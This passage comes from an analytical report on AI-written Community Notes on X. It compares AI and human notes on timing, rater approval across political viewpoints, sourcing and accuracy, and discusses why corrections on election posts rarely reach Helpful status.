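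If the Community Writer first handled a post within 45 minutes of its creation, it can try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources. It also looks for a better version one hour and three hours after it submits a note that hasn't reached Helpful. Another rejector blocks revisions that change too little, and a separate model deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. In June, second attempts led to Helpful notes on 58 posts and revisions led to them on 78, so nearly all the output comes from the first pass.

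### How much speed and coverage models add

The main figures on speed and coverage come from Miller and colleagues, who run both the programme and its largest AI writer. When the Community Writer and at least one other writer proposed notes on the same post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. Against other AI writers alone, it was first on 95% of posts.

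Early access probably explains much of that lead. A tenth of the posts in the largest feed arrive within nine minutes of publication. Li and Bakker's model, by contrast, received posts only after enough users had flagged them. On the 814 posts that had notes from both the model and volunteers, 66.0% of the human notes came before the model's.

Drafting takes little time. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvoNote, a system for health posts, drafts a note in under two minutes on average. EvoNote was tested offline, so it already had the posts. On X, a note drafted in two minutes is still late if the post took ten hours to reach the writer.

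The number of Helpful notes, counting those from people and models together, has also grown. X gained 86.0% more of them per day in the 28 days ending September 20, 2026 than in the 28 days ending September 1, 2025, just before the first AI writer arrived that month. This comparison can't separate the effect of AI writers from other changes over the year, such as changes in the number of active raters or the amount of contested news.

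The number of human notes may also have fallen, even though the total rose. For every 100 notes before the increase, there were 186 after it. If the Community Writer still supplied 52% of Helpful notes, as it did in June, all other writers together supplied about 89, or 11% fewer than before. This is only a rough estimate because it combines figures from different months, but it suggests that models replaced some human notes as well as adding new ones.

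Among posts with a Helpful note in June 2026, 42% had proposed notes only from AI writers, 30% only from people, and 28% from both. Miller and colleagues infer from the 42% that volunteers saw the model's note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some of those posts would otherwise have gone without a note, but on others the model may have been quicker than a volunteer who would have written one, and the figure doesn't separate the two. The 30% is clearer evidence that people still notice posts, or know facts, that models miss, because Miller and colleagues counted even deleted Community Writer notes as AI proposals.

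Outside counts support the claims that model-written notes have grown, but not the claims about speed. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day that autumn. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* used X's public data and found that their share had reached half by May 2026.

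The coverage figures also leave out misleading posts that never get a Helpful note. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, sampled 189 misleading posts on October 19, 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that only 13 of them carried a note the next day.

That gap existed even though people had drafted notes. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a false story that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. Writers proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about it, but only about 2% were Helpful when she checked, so more drafting would have done little for those posts.

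### What a model can't look up

Renée DiResta has studied election rumours over several campaigns, and in October 2026 she described what she had learned from building an AI writer for the midterms. Several models sort posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and she approves each note before it goes to raters. Her bot often can't reach the best source, because many state and local government websites block automated retrieval, as do social platforms. An election official might explain the torn envelopes on Facebook, where a person can read the answer but the bot can't. The bot then can't use that information until a reporter or fact-checker publishes it elsewhere.

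Access to posts on X depends partly on who runs the writer. DiResta could get them by paying X for access or for Grok, whereas the Community Writer's models can search all public posts there. Li and Bakker's pipeline also used Grok to search X, yet only 4.2% of its notes cited the platform, compared with 18.7% of human notes on the same posts. It cited Reuters more often than volunteers did (7.7% against 1.6%). Access may not be the only reason for these differences, since the prompt asked for outlets from across the political spectrum.

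Breaking news is harder to check, because the fact that would settle a rumour may not be online. If the rumour is about missing ballot envelopes, for example, somebody has to ask the county what happened to them, and on election day the officials who know are busy running the election. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a website called Rumor Control that quickly answered viral claims. A similar site would give a model a source to cite.

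Without such a source, a model may take an empty search as proof that a claim is false. Young found that his bot often declared that something hadn't happened after seeing only a small sample of search results. His prompt includes a bad note and a good note about the rumours in late August 2025 that President Trump had died. The bad note calls the rumours false. The good one says only that Reuters reported him golfing on August 29, which is less satisfying to read but claims no more than the source establishes.

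Models can also get recent events wrong because their training data are older. The CJR found an AI draft that placed a September 2025 incident after the end of Trump's presidency, which apparently did not account for his second term. Raters kept it off the site. In October 2025, another AI draft claimed that a news clip of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017, although the footage was new. X never displayed that note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it for a post he later deleted. Human ratings determine whether a note appears beneath a post, but contributors can see and copy drafts before then.

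### Fabricated images and jokes

Search is also a poor way to expose fabricated images. Li and Bakker's writer had no reverse image search and no access to SynthID, Google's tool for detecting an invisible watermark in AI-generated content. Volunteers later wrote notes on 73% of the posts about AI-generated content that the writer had dropped for lack of evidence. Some of those notes may have been wrong, but the figure suggests that people often had evidence or skills that the model lacked.

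EvoNote converts images and video into captions before it begins its research. In a test of 100 image captions and 100 video captions, three annotators judged by majority vote that 95% of the image captions and 96% of the video captions kept the content needed for a correction. Such captions are good enough for checking a health claim in a screenshot, but less useful for detecting a fake, since a generated picture of a bin full of envelopes could have the same caption as a real one. The Community Writer compares the images themselves, but its screenshot check works best on old pictures with new captions, because a newly generated picture may have no earlier original to match.

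A model can write an accurate but unnecessary note on a satirical post. Li and Bakker prompt their models to look for parody accounts and joking replies, and Young added a filter for sarcasm. Even so, raters said the note wasn't needed in an average of 36.6% of the ratings below Helpful for Li and Bakker's notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker found that raters often gave this reason when the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

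R Street, a US think tank, also found that this was the most common complaint about AI notes, and attributes it to notes on posts that make no factual claim. Users can request a note on a post that contains nothing to correct. R Street recommends screening posts before drafting. Li and Bakker's writer already did this and dropped 29.0% of posts as not needing a note, so screening at best reduces the problem.

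## How people rate model-written notes against human-written ones

Studies conflict on whether model-written or human-written notes have the higher raw success rate. In Li and Bakker's study, 13.07% of their AI writer's notes became Helpful, compared with 18.02% of the notes that volunteers wrote on the same posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), an R Street study of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that 18.0% of AI writers' notes across the whole programme became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Both results can be right because they compare different sets of notes.

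### Li and Bakker's field study

Li and Bakker ran their AI note writer on X from November 1, 2025 to January 31, 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. The study excludes notes by other AI writers. In total, 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings while using Community Notes as usual, not as recruits in an experiment.

The main analysis puts ratings on the same 0-to-1 scale as the scoring formula. It predicts each rating from the rater's viewpoint (f_u) and whether a model wrote the note, and adjusts for differences in rater leniency and note quality. For a rater whose viewpoint is exactly in the centre, a model-written note scores 0.104 higher than a human-written one, which scores about 0.785.

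The advantage depends on the rater's viewpoint. Li and Bakker's estimates give

advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 f_u − 0.190 f_u²

The middle term makes the model-written notes' advantage larger on the left than on the right, and the last term reduces it towards both extremes. For a left-leaning rater with f_u = −0.5, the advantage is 0.104 + 0.0435 − 0.0475 = 0.100. For a right-leaning rater with f_u = +0.5, it is 0.104 − 0.0435 − 0.0475 = 0.013. The advantage reaches zero at about −1.0 and +0.55. To the right of +0.55, the formula predicts that human notes do better, though a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends.

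Li and Bakker also sorted raters into three groups, with the boundaries at −0.15 and +0.15:

| Raters | Average share of Helpful ratings, model-written notes | Average share of Helpful ratings, human notes | Model's advantage in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

Among right-leaning raters, the simple averages still favour the model by almost six points, while the regression shows almost no difference. The averages count every note equally, even if only two or three people from that group rated it. The regression gives more weight to notes with many ratings and adjusts for each rater's leniency. Right-leaning raters therefore seem to have a slight preference for the model's notes or none, but they don't rate them lower than the human-written ones.

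This imbalance matters because the bridging algorithm counts only the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. Suppose equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning raters judge a note, and their viewpoints are equally far from zero. An advantage of 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right would raise the helpfulness score by their average, about 0.05, before the penalty reduces it. The formula would treat the rest as a slight slant to the left.

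The advantage of model-written notes also depends on the statistical model. It is 0.096 on posts that have both kinds of note, and 0.088 after adjusting for length, number of links, reading level and tone. It falls to 0.066 in a version that allows for differences between posts instead of between notes. All three estimates are statistically significant.

The model's advantage was largest on health and medicine (0.170) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (0.145), where authoritative sources are easy to find. It was 0.113 on politics and elections, 0.074 on wars and international affairs, and 0.031 on AI-generated content, the last of which is too small to distinguish from zero. The health advantage could also be zero, since it drops to 0.117, with a standard error of 0.071, on posts that volunteers had also written about.

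### When the same people rate both notes

If different people rated the two kinds of note, the averages could differ because of the raters rather than the notes. Li and Bakker therefore repeated the comparison using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. When they ran X's scoring formula on these ratings alone, the model's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Within the same post, the estimated difference was 0.019, small but statistically significant.

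Both averages are far below the 0.40 that a note needs to become Helpful, partly because each note had only about eight ratings left and the penalty lowers scores when ratings are few. On these ratings, 2.40% of the model's notes and 1.89% of the human notes would have reached that status, and chance could explain the difference.

Another comparison is between the ratings that one person gave to a model-written note and a human note on the same post. Li and Bakker found 21,978 such pairs of ratings. In 71.0% of them, the person rated both notes the same. In the rest, the person rated the model's note higher 54.4% of the time. The model's note was therefore rated higher in about 16% of all pairs, and the human note in about 13%.

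A rater who likes one note a little better may still mark both Helpful, so a tie doesn't prove that the rater saw no difference. But the formula uses only the rating, so a preference too weak to change the rating doesn't affect what X displays.

In one comparison, model-written notes had no advantage over human-written ones. It covered 606 posts where both kinds of note had enough ratings for X to calculate a score. When each post counts once, the model's note scored higher 46.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 42.8% to 50.1%), and the average difference in scores was practically zero. The model's note scored higher in 52.3% of the 1,020 possible pairs, but that figure counts posts with several human notes more than once.

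These scores are reduced for notes with few ratings, which hurt the model more because its notes usually came later. Even so, the 0.104 estimate is near the top of the range, and comparisons of notes on the same post suggest a much smaller advantage. That estimate is also for a single AI writer, which Li and Bakker built and had refined for about a month.

### Why the Helpful rates point in opposite directions

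Li and Bakker's AI writer received posts only after users had flagged them, so volunteers had often already written notes on them. An earlier note has more time to collect ratings and tends to be displayed more prominently. The median human-written note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median model-written note.

Many of the model's notes therefore received too few ratings to become Helpful. Only 69.8% received at least ten, the practical minimum for Helpful status, compared with 86.0% of the human notes. Among notes with at least ten ratings, 18.7% of the model's and 20.9% of the human ones became Helpful. If the model's notes had reached ten ratings as often as the human notes and still succeeded at the same 18.7% rate, their overall Helpful rate would have been 16.1% (0.860 × 18.7%) instead of 13.1%. Too few ratings thus account for about three-fifths of the five-point gap in overall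 Helpful rates.

The remaining gap disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings. In that group, 27.9% of the model's notes and 27.0% of the volunteers' became Helpful. This comparison is less reliable because a note probably gains ratings after X displays it, so some notes may have reached 30 ratings because they had already become Helpful.

Comparing notes that appeared at about the same time avoids this problem. When the model and a volunteer wrote within 30 minutes of each other, 21.6% of the model's notes and 20.7% of the human notes became Helpful. This comparison includes only 102 of the model's notes, too few to establish that either side was better, but the result fits the explanation that the model's notes were at a disadvantage because they appeared later.

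Purnell's comparison has a different problem. Volunteers can write about any post, including one that few people see, while AI writers choose from posts that users have flagged. Volunteers also do better on flagged posts. On the posts that Li and Bakker's writer covered, 18.02% of human notes became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes in general and the 18.0% that Purnell found for AI notes. The choice of posts could therefore explain most or all of the AI writers' lead. This comparison is indirect, since one writer's posts may not represent those of all AI writers.

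Other differences between the two groups also favour the AI writers:

- In Purnell's data, 17.6% of human notes say that the post is *not* misleading. X never displays such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. If none of them counted as Helpful, leaving them out would raise the human rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%.
- AI writers received only English posts during Li and Bakker's study, while volunteers write in many languages. In a sample of 3,058 posts that had notes from volunteers but not from Li and Bakker's writer, only 53% were in English.
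- X lets successful AI writers submit more. According to Miller and colleagues, a hit rate of 10% allows up to 50 notes a day, and a hit rate of 20% allows 500. A pooled average for AI writers therefore gives the good ones extra weight.

The quota isn't the whole explanation, because Miller and colleagues cite Indicator's finding that AI writers had both a higher median Helpful rate and a higher pooled one. The typical volunteer's rate is easy to beat, though. Even with its late start, Li and Bakker's writer had a higher Helpful rate than 84.7% of individual human writers, or 78.4% of those who had written at least 30 notes.

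The 18.0% may also be out of date. In June 2026, by Miller and colleagues' counts, the Community Writer made a first attempt at a note on about 38,700 posts and had a note rated Helpful on about 3,560 of them, or 9.2%. These figures count posts instead of notes and include notes that the Community Writer later deleted, so they aren't directly comparable with Purnell's. Still, one would expect a lower rate from a writer that also works through feeds in which fewer users have asked for a note.

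The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated Helpful, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be rated Helpful as those of volunteers and other AI writers combined.

### Success among notes that reached a verdict

A Helpful rate counts every note still at Needs More Ratings as a failure. Purnell therefore proposes a *verdict success rate*, which leaves these notes out:

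verdict success rate = Helpful notes ÷ (Helpful notes + Not Helpful notes)

This rate is 88.8% for AI writers (5,673 ÷ 6,391) and 68.5% for volunteers (35,118 ÷ 51,248). The seven AI accounts with more than 2,000 notes each were all above 86%, but two smaller ones scored only 31.6% and 46.2%, so using a model doesn't guarantee good notes.

Only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict, and those notes aren't a random sample. If left- and right-leaning raters disagree about a note, X can keep it at Needs More Ratings no matter how many people rate it, and the note is left out of the verdict success rate. So the 88.8% success rate for AI notes doesn't mean that the same share of all AI notes would succeed if enough people rated them.

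Some of the difference again comes from the choice of posts. Applying the same formula to Li and Bakker's figures gives 92% for the model and 81% for volunteers on the same posts. This 11-point lead is about half the 20-point lead in Purnell's data.

Deleting notes can also raise the rate. Suppose a writer has ten Helpful and ten Not Helpful notes, for a rate of 50%. If it had deleted eight of the Not Helpful ones after their first few ratings, the rate would be 10 ÷ 12, or 83%, with the same drafts. The Community Writer now deletes notes in this way, sometimes after three ratings. Purnell's data end before the June 2026 version that Miller and colleagues describe, so deletion may have contributed little to the 88.8%, but anyone repeating the study now would have to count deleted notes as failures. Miller and colleagues do this by grouping deleted and Not Helpful notes as "low quality".

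Both studies found that raters rarely reject model-written notes outright. In Li and Bakker's sample, 1.12% of the model's notes ended up with Not Helpful status, against 4.13% of human notes, and the gap remains among notes with at least 10, 30 or 50 ratings. Purnell's figures are 2.3% and 4.1%.

Verdicts on AI notes may also be more stable. Purnell's timing data include 7,423 AI notes and 64,971 human notes that left the "Needs More Ratings" status at some point. If the verdict success rate covers the same notes, about 14% of the AI notes and 21% of the human notes later lost their verdict.

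### The reasons raters give

Li and Bakker compared the reasons raters ticked for model-written and human-written notes on the same post, while Purnell pooled ratings from all posts. Each percentage below is the share of favourable or unfavourable ratings in which the rater ticked that reason. Raters can tick several reasons.

| Reason | Li and Bakker: model | Li and Bakker: human | Purnell: AI | Purnell: human |
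|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Favourable ratings* | | | | |
| Cites good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| Addresses the claim | 69.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 65.4% |
| *Unfavourable ratings* | | | | |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 39.2% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
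| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 49.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% | 31.9% | 31.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% | 50.6% | 42.4% |

In both studies, raters found the model-written notes better sourced and less biased. Purnell suggests that this explains their success with the bridging algorithm, since an argumentative note alienates raters on one side. Model-written notes on politics reached Helpful status 15.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for human notes, although the choice of posts affects this comparison too.

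Better sources and a calmer tone didn't make raters less likely to call a note incorrect. Perhaps the models made as many mistakes as volunteers did, or perhaps raters also tick "incorrect" when a note contradicts something they believe. We can't tell which from the tag, because it records only what raters thought.

Each percentage in the table is a share of complaints, and model-written notes receive complaints less often. In Purnell's data, 31.8% of ratings on AI notes and 35.3% of those on human notes were Not Helpful. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives how often raters made each complaint across all ratings. Raters called AI notes incorrect in 10.1% of ratings and human notes in 11.2%. They called AI notes unnecessary in 16.1% of ratings and human notes in 15.0%.

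The eight-point gap for "not needed" therefore shrinks to about one point. "Not needed" stands out among complaints about AI notes partly because raters complain less about bias and opinion in them. It is still the most common complaint, and the gap was larger in Li and Bakker's study, where both kinds of note were on the same posts.

### What the two kinds of note cite

Every AI note in Purnell's data had a link, compared with 87.8% of human notes, and AI notes averaged 2.2 links while human notes averaged 1.4. Li and Bakker's AI writer produced longer notes than volunteers did (36 words compared with 27), and wrote them at about a tenth-grade reading level, compared with seventh grade for volunteers.

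Li and Bakker compared the quality of the sources by looking up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets. They coded its ratings for factual reporting from 0 to 5, and the model's sources averaged 3.48 while the volunteers' averaged 3.21. But the ratings covered only 57.9% of the model's links and 38.4% of the volunteers'. Many of the unrated links went to social media, where a link may lead to a rumour or to the original of a misused video. So the model chose slightly better news outlets, but its evidence may not have been better overall.

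The model cited the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%, compared with 0.7% and 1.1% of human notes. The model and the volunteers cited Wikipedia about equally often. Volunteers cited X itself far more, and their notes that linked to X were rated about 0.08 higher than those that didn't, while the model's notes were rated almost the same with or without such a link. Li and Bakker point out that these links often lead to the original source of a claim or clip. Volunteers may have been better at picking posts that confirmed or refuted a claim, although the data show only a correlation.

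Purnell's totals show a different pattern for links to X. It was the site AI writers cited most, making up 8.0% of their links but only 2.3% of human links. These figures are shares of links rather than notes, and they cover all AI writers, some of which may search X more thoroughly than Li and Bakker's did. The human notes also cover a wider range of posts, including many cryptocurrency scams, for which volunteers often cite a scam-detection service. Heavy reliance on mainstream outlets may therefore be more a feature of Li and Bakker's writer than of model-written notes in general.

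Human-written notes with more links got better ratings, but model-written notes with more links did not. Raters called the sources irrelevant equally often in both kinds of note (15.9%), so citing better-known outlets didn't make the model's sources seem more relevant. Right-leaning raters may trust some of those outlets less, which could help explain why they preferred the model's notes less strongly, but Li and Bakker didn't test whether a source's effect depends on the rater's viewpoint.

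### Jokes corrected as claims

R Street gives three examples of accurate AI notes that raters judged Not Helpful. In one, the model correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a pop-culture joke that made no claim about the character's origin, so there was nothing to correct.

Another note correctly said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but this didn't matter because the post was about the discussion there. The post did make a point that somebody could have examined, and the model checked the person's location instead.

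In the remaining case, the model found the exact source of a viral clip that somebody had posted as entertainment. The note could have been valuable if the person had presented the clip as news footage. Checking each sentence of the notes against its sources would have caught none of these three errors, because whether a note is needed depends on how readers will understand the post.

Another of Purnell's results suggests that AI writers do well when they recognise satire, but it shows little about how often they miss it. AI notes in the category "satire/joke" became Helpful 25.9% of the time, compared with 6.6% for human notes. Purnell sorted the notes by keywords in their own text. The category would therefore include a note explaining that a quotation comes from a satirical website, but it would probably exclude a note that takes a joke literally, because such a note is unlikely to mention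 jokes or satire.

Purnell also connects unnecessary notes with the fact that AI writers label 100% of the posts they write about as misleading. But their only other option in X's interface is not to write a note, so the figure would be 100% even if they never misread a joke. Better evidence would be how often AI writers submit notes on posts that readers clearly understand as jokes.

A rater may also call a note "not needed" because they agree with a misleading post, even if the model read the post correctly. That can't easily explain the gap in Li and Bakker's study, where raters made this complaint less often about volunteers' notes on the same posts. But about two-thirds of the human notes had appeared before the model's, and some raters may have felt that a second note added nothing. Comparing only notes that were first on their post would show how much of the gap comes from repetition.

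### What the AI label may do to ratings

X tells raters when a model wrote a note. Miller and colleagues describe purple text that identifies the note as AI-generated, both on the rating form and on the note's page. Li and Bakker's notes also carried such a label. Their 0.104 therefore reflects both the model's text and the label, and neither they nor Purnell varied the label to separate the two effects.

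The label could lower or raise ratings. Some raters may distrust anything an AI system writes. De and colleagues sorted the suggestions that raters made on Collaborative Notes into categories, one of which was "AI Resistance". Other raters may assume that an AI system is politically neutral or has searched more thoroughly than a volunteer. The advantage of the text alone would be 0.134 if the label lowered ratings by 0.03, and 0.074 if it raised them by the same amount.

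Participants in the Supernotes study usually preferred the model's note without knowing which one the model had written. But the model's notes were summaries of volunteers' notes, so this can't show how raters would judge ordinary AI notes without the label.

Some evidence suggests that labelling a note as AI-written doesn't stop people from rating it. Among Li and Bakker's notes that appeared within 30 minutes of a human one, the model's notes received a median of 64 ratings and the volunteers' notes received 55, a difference that chance could explain. If many raters had skipped labelled notes, the model's notes would probably have received fewer ratings than the volunteers'. The label could still change who rates, for example if people who dislike AI stay away and enthusiasts take their place.

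Its effect might also fade as people get used to AI notes. Purnell found that AI notes at first took longer than human notes to reach a verdict, but by early 2026 the median for both was close to five hours. Purnell takes this as a sign that raters had adapted, but AI writers may instead have been getting posts sooner or choosing ones that drew ratings faster.

X could test whether labeling notes as model-written affects their ratings by hiding the label from a random half of raters and comparing how the two halves judge the same notes. Splitting the results by viewpoint would also show whether right-leaning raters respond to the label or to the text. Hiding the label permanently would be harder to justify, because raters who don't know a model wrote a note can't watch for the mistakes models tend to make.

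## The difference between helpful and accurate

A note is accurate if what it says is true and its source supports it. X labels a note Helpful based only on how people rate it. Raters can reject an accurate note because it is irrelevant, clumsy or unwelcome, or approve a false one because it sounds right.

Before the 2026 midterms, a post claimed that 30 people in San Diego had illegally registered to vote using mailbox addresses at a UPS store. As IBTimes UK reports, X displayed an accurate note explaining that the addresses belonged to homes in the same development.

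Accurate notes stayed hidden after the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2, 2026. Posts claimed that an update of 24,000 ballots contained no votes for Spencer Pratt, the prominent conservative challenger, and one post got 4.6 million views. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim, but none of the notes reached Helpful status.

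Raters also reject inaccurate notes. In autumn 2025, CJR found a model-written draft that called Donald Trump, then in his second term as president, a "private citizen", and raters kept the draft off the site.

Wrong notes that X did display are harder to find, because somebody has to recheck what raters have already approved. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, told CJR that she had definitely seen inaccurate notes, but the article gives no example that X displayed. The closest cases come from Wu and colleagues' test, in which a model judged that some health notes rated Helpful misrepresented what they cited. A note that does this is wrong about its evidence even if its conclusion is true.

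### What a high accuracy rate leaves out

Suppose writers propose 1,000 notes, of which 900 are accurate. Raters pass 12% of the accurate notes and 4% of the inaccurate ones. These rates are invented, but with them 11.2% of all notes would be displayed, which is close to the share in X's data.

| | Displayed | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 108 | 792 | 900 |
| Inaccurate | 4 | 96 | 100 |
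| All notes | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

Of the 112 displayed notes, 108 (96.4%) are accurate. Most of the credit belongs to the writers rather than the raters, because 90% of the drafts were accurate. If the raters had chosen at random, 90% of the displayed notes would still have been accurate. The raters passed accurate notes at three times the rate of inaccurate ones. Had they been just as selective when only half the drafts were accurate, 75% of the displayed notes would have been accurate.

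The 96.4% accuracy rate also leaves out the 792 accurate notes that nobody outside the programme sees. If both pass rates fell by half, to 6% and 2%, the platform would display half as many notes and 846 accurate ones would stay hidden, but the displayed notes would still be 96.4% accurate.

Some of the hidden notes aren't useful, but the accuracy of the displayed notes doesn't show how many useful ones are hidden.

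The number of false notes also depends on volume. If models produced ten times as many drafts and the pass rates held, X would display 40 false notes instead of 4 and 1,080 accurate notes instead of 108, so 96.4% of displayed notes would still be accurate. Most people would consider that a good trade. The trade would be worse if the extra drafts were less accurate, or if they were wrong in ways that raters find persuasive.

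### What checks of accuracy have found

In the best-known expert check, published in *JAMA* in 2024, Allen and colleagues judged 97% of a sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The notes dated from December 2022 to December 2023, so people wrote them, and they could draw on a large published literature. Someone writing a note about a rumour over last night's vote count has much less evidence to use. The 97% figure is therefore good evidence about vaccine notes in 2023, but weaker evidence about other notes.

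Allen and colleagues' 97% figure concerns whether the notes were right, while Wu and colleagues tested whether a reader who followed a note's link would find support for it there. About a quarter of the Helpful health notes in Wu and colleagues' test failed that check. Both results can be true, because an accurate note can carry a link that doesn't support it. Wu and colleagues' standard is stricter, and it matters more for models, which can produce a correct-sounding sentence and a relevant-looking link separately.

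The evidence on model-written notes is much more limited. CJR found "numerous" AI notes in autumn 2025 that were inaccurate or left out crucial context, but it gave no count, so there is no error rate to compare with the 97%. It judged the AI notes not obviously better or worse than human ones, with large differences between AI writers. Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the programme's most active accounts, wrote the false note about the "No Kings" protest in Boston and later acknowledged the mistake with a screenshot of the note.

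X displayed none of the wrong notes that CJR described. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that raters caught the errors. In CJR's analysis, well over three-quarters of all notes since September 2025 still had no verdict, so the wrong notes may have stayed hidden because nobody examined them closely.

Li and Bakker and Purnell measured how raters judged model-written notes, but neither study includes an expert audit comparable to the one on vaccines. Their results therefore don't show how many of the displayed model-written notes are accurate. To find out, experts would have to check a random sample of those notes, preferably without knowing that a model wrote them.

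### Why corrections on divisive subjects rarely appear

The largest study of the notes X leaves hidden is *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in July 2026. It covers about 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, everything X had released by March 2025. Among notes that called a post misleading, 11.97% reached Helpful status, 2.81% reached Not Helpful, and 85.22% had no verdict.

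Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined what the algorithm's single viewpoint number represents outside the United States. They estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament each account follows, then compared these estimates with the algorithm's numbers in 13 countries. In every country, the algorithm's numbers reflected the main political divide, even though they were computed from ratings alone. In the US, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a slant below zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a slant above zero.

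A note's slant depends heavily on whose post it corrects. A note that splits raters along party lines scores near zero even if it is accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system leaves divisive posts uncorrected by design.

They then looked at four elections, from a month before each vote to a week after it:

| Election | Election notes that reached Helpful | All notes in the same period |
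|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| UK general, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| French legislative, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| German federal, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In the US, election notes reached Helpful less than half as often as notes in general, and in the other countries about a quarter less often. The real gap is wider because the right-hand column includes the election notes. For comparison, 39% of notes reached Helpful when they were about scams, frauds and impersonation, which hardly anyone defends.

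The most politically influential accounts benefit especially from this. Among posts on which somebody had proposed a note, only 3% of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign ended up with a note rated Helpful.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured the notes' status and did not check whether they were accurate. Elections may attract more bad notes from partisans who want a warning under an opponent's post, and raters would be right to reject those. The study ends before AI writers arrived, so it can't show whether calmer drafts would narrow the gap. Purnell's figures for politics suggest they might, although AI notes on the topic still failed far more often than they succeeded.

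The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, came closer to the missing test by looking for misleading posts about the 2024 US election on which somebody had proposed an accurate note. Fortune (2024) reports that X was not displaying those notes on 209 of 283 posts, or 74%. CCDH was hardly neutral, since it judged both the posts and the notes itself, and X had sued it a year earlier in a case that the court dismissed. Still, if even half its judgements were sound, poor quality doesn't fully explain why election notes aren't displayed.

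IDZ (2025), a German research institute for democracy and civil society, found that X had published only 2,228 of 35,508 German-language notes, about 6%, after a median of 19 hours. IDZ points to both low participation and the need for agreement across political backgrounds. In a small language community, a note may go unpublished because too few people from one side saw it, rather than because they disagreed with it.

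### How to read the midterm count

In October 2026, NewsGuard found that X had failed to flag 176 of 189 posts (93.1%) that made false claims about the midterms. NewsGuard incorrectly described this as 93.1% of false claims, and The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* quotes that wording. NewsGuard was tracking only 27 claims, so a claim that many people repeated counts many times in the figure.

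NewsGuard found the posts by matching them to its own database of debunked claims. The 189 are therefore not a random sample of false posts on X, and the percentage doesn't measure how much election misinformation goes uncorrected overall. But the selection probably makes the result more damaging, because every claim already had a published rebuttal and so should have been among the easier ones to correct.

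Some notes may have appeared after NewsGuard stopped checking, a day after it reviewed the posts. But a delay doesn't explain why older posts had no notes. One from March 2026 presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud. A judge had ordered the extension because a new rule confused voters about where to vote. The post went more than seven months without a note and gathered over 270,000 views.

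The count doesn't separate posts with no proposed note from posts on which raters failed to agree. Faster drafting by models would help only with the first group. In an earlier count, from the first week of the Israel–Hamas war in October 2023, NewsGuard found notes on 32% of the 250 most popular posts with false war stories. It warned that it had built the two samples differently, so the fall from 32% to 7% doesn't show a trend.

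DiResta's election bot ran into both problems. Its note on the false story about James Talarico's mental health received five ratings, half the practical minimum for Helpful, so it failed more for lack of ratings than because raters rejected it. Other notes got plenty of attention and still failed. Raters reacted very negatively to notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer, while notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, reached Helpful.

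Raters also tended to reject notes that went beyond the exact claim in a post. When a local mail theft turned into a story about a rigged national election, DiResta had hoped the bot could add research on voter fraud in general. Fact-checkers normally include that background in their articles, but some raters treat it as argument when it appears in a note under a post.

These results affect what an AI writer covers next, because X limits how many notes a writer with a low hit rate can submit. DiResta's bot began writing about health partly to raise its output. A writer that sticks to contested election claims will be allowed fewer notes than one that corrects celebrity gossip, even if every note it writes is accurate. The supply of political notes can therefore shrink without anyone deciding to avoid politics.

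### Should facts need consent from both sides?

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which certifies fact-checking organisations, thinks the rule itself is wrong. Mündges (2026) sets out its position in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*: "Facts do not require a consensus vote to be accurate." If a correction needs approval from people who usually disagree, the side it embarrasses can block it.

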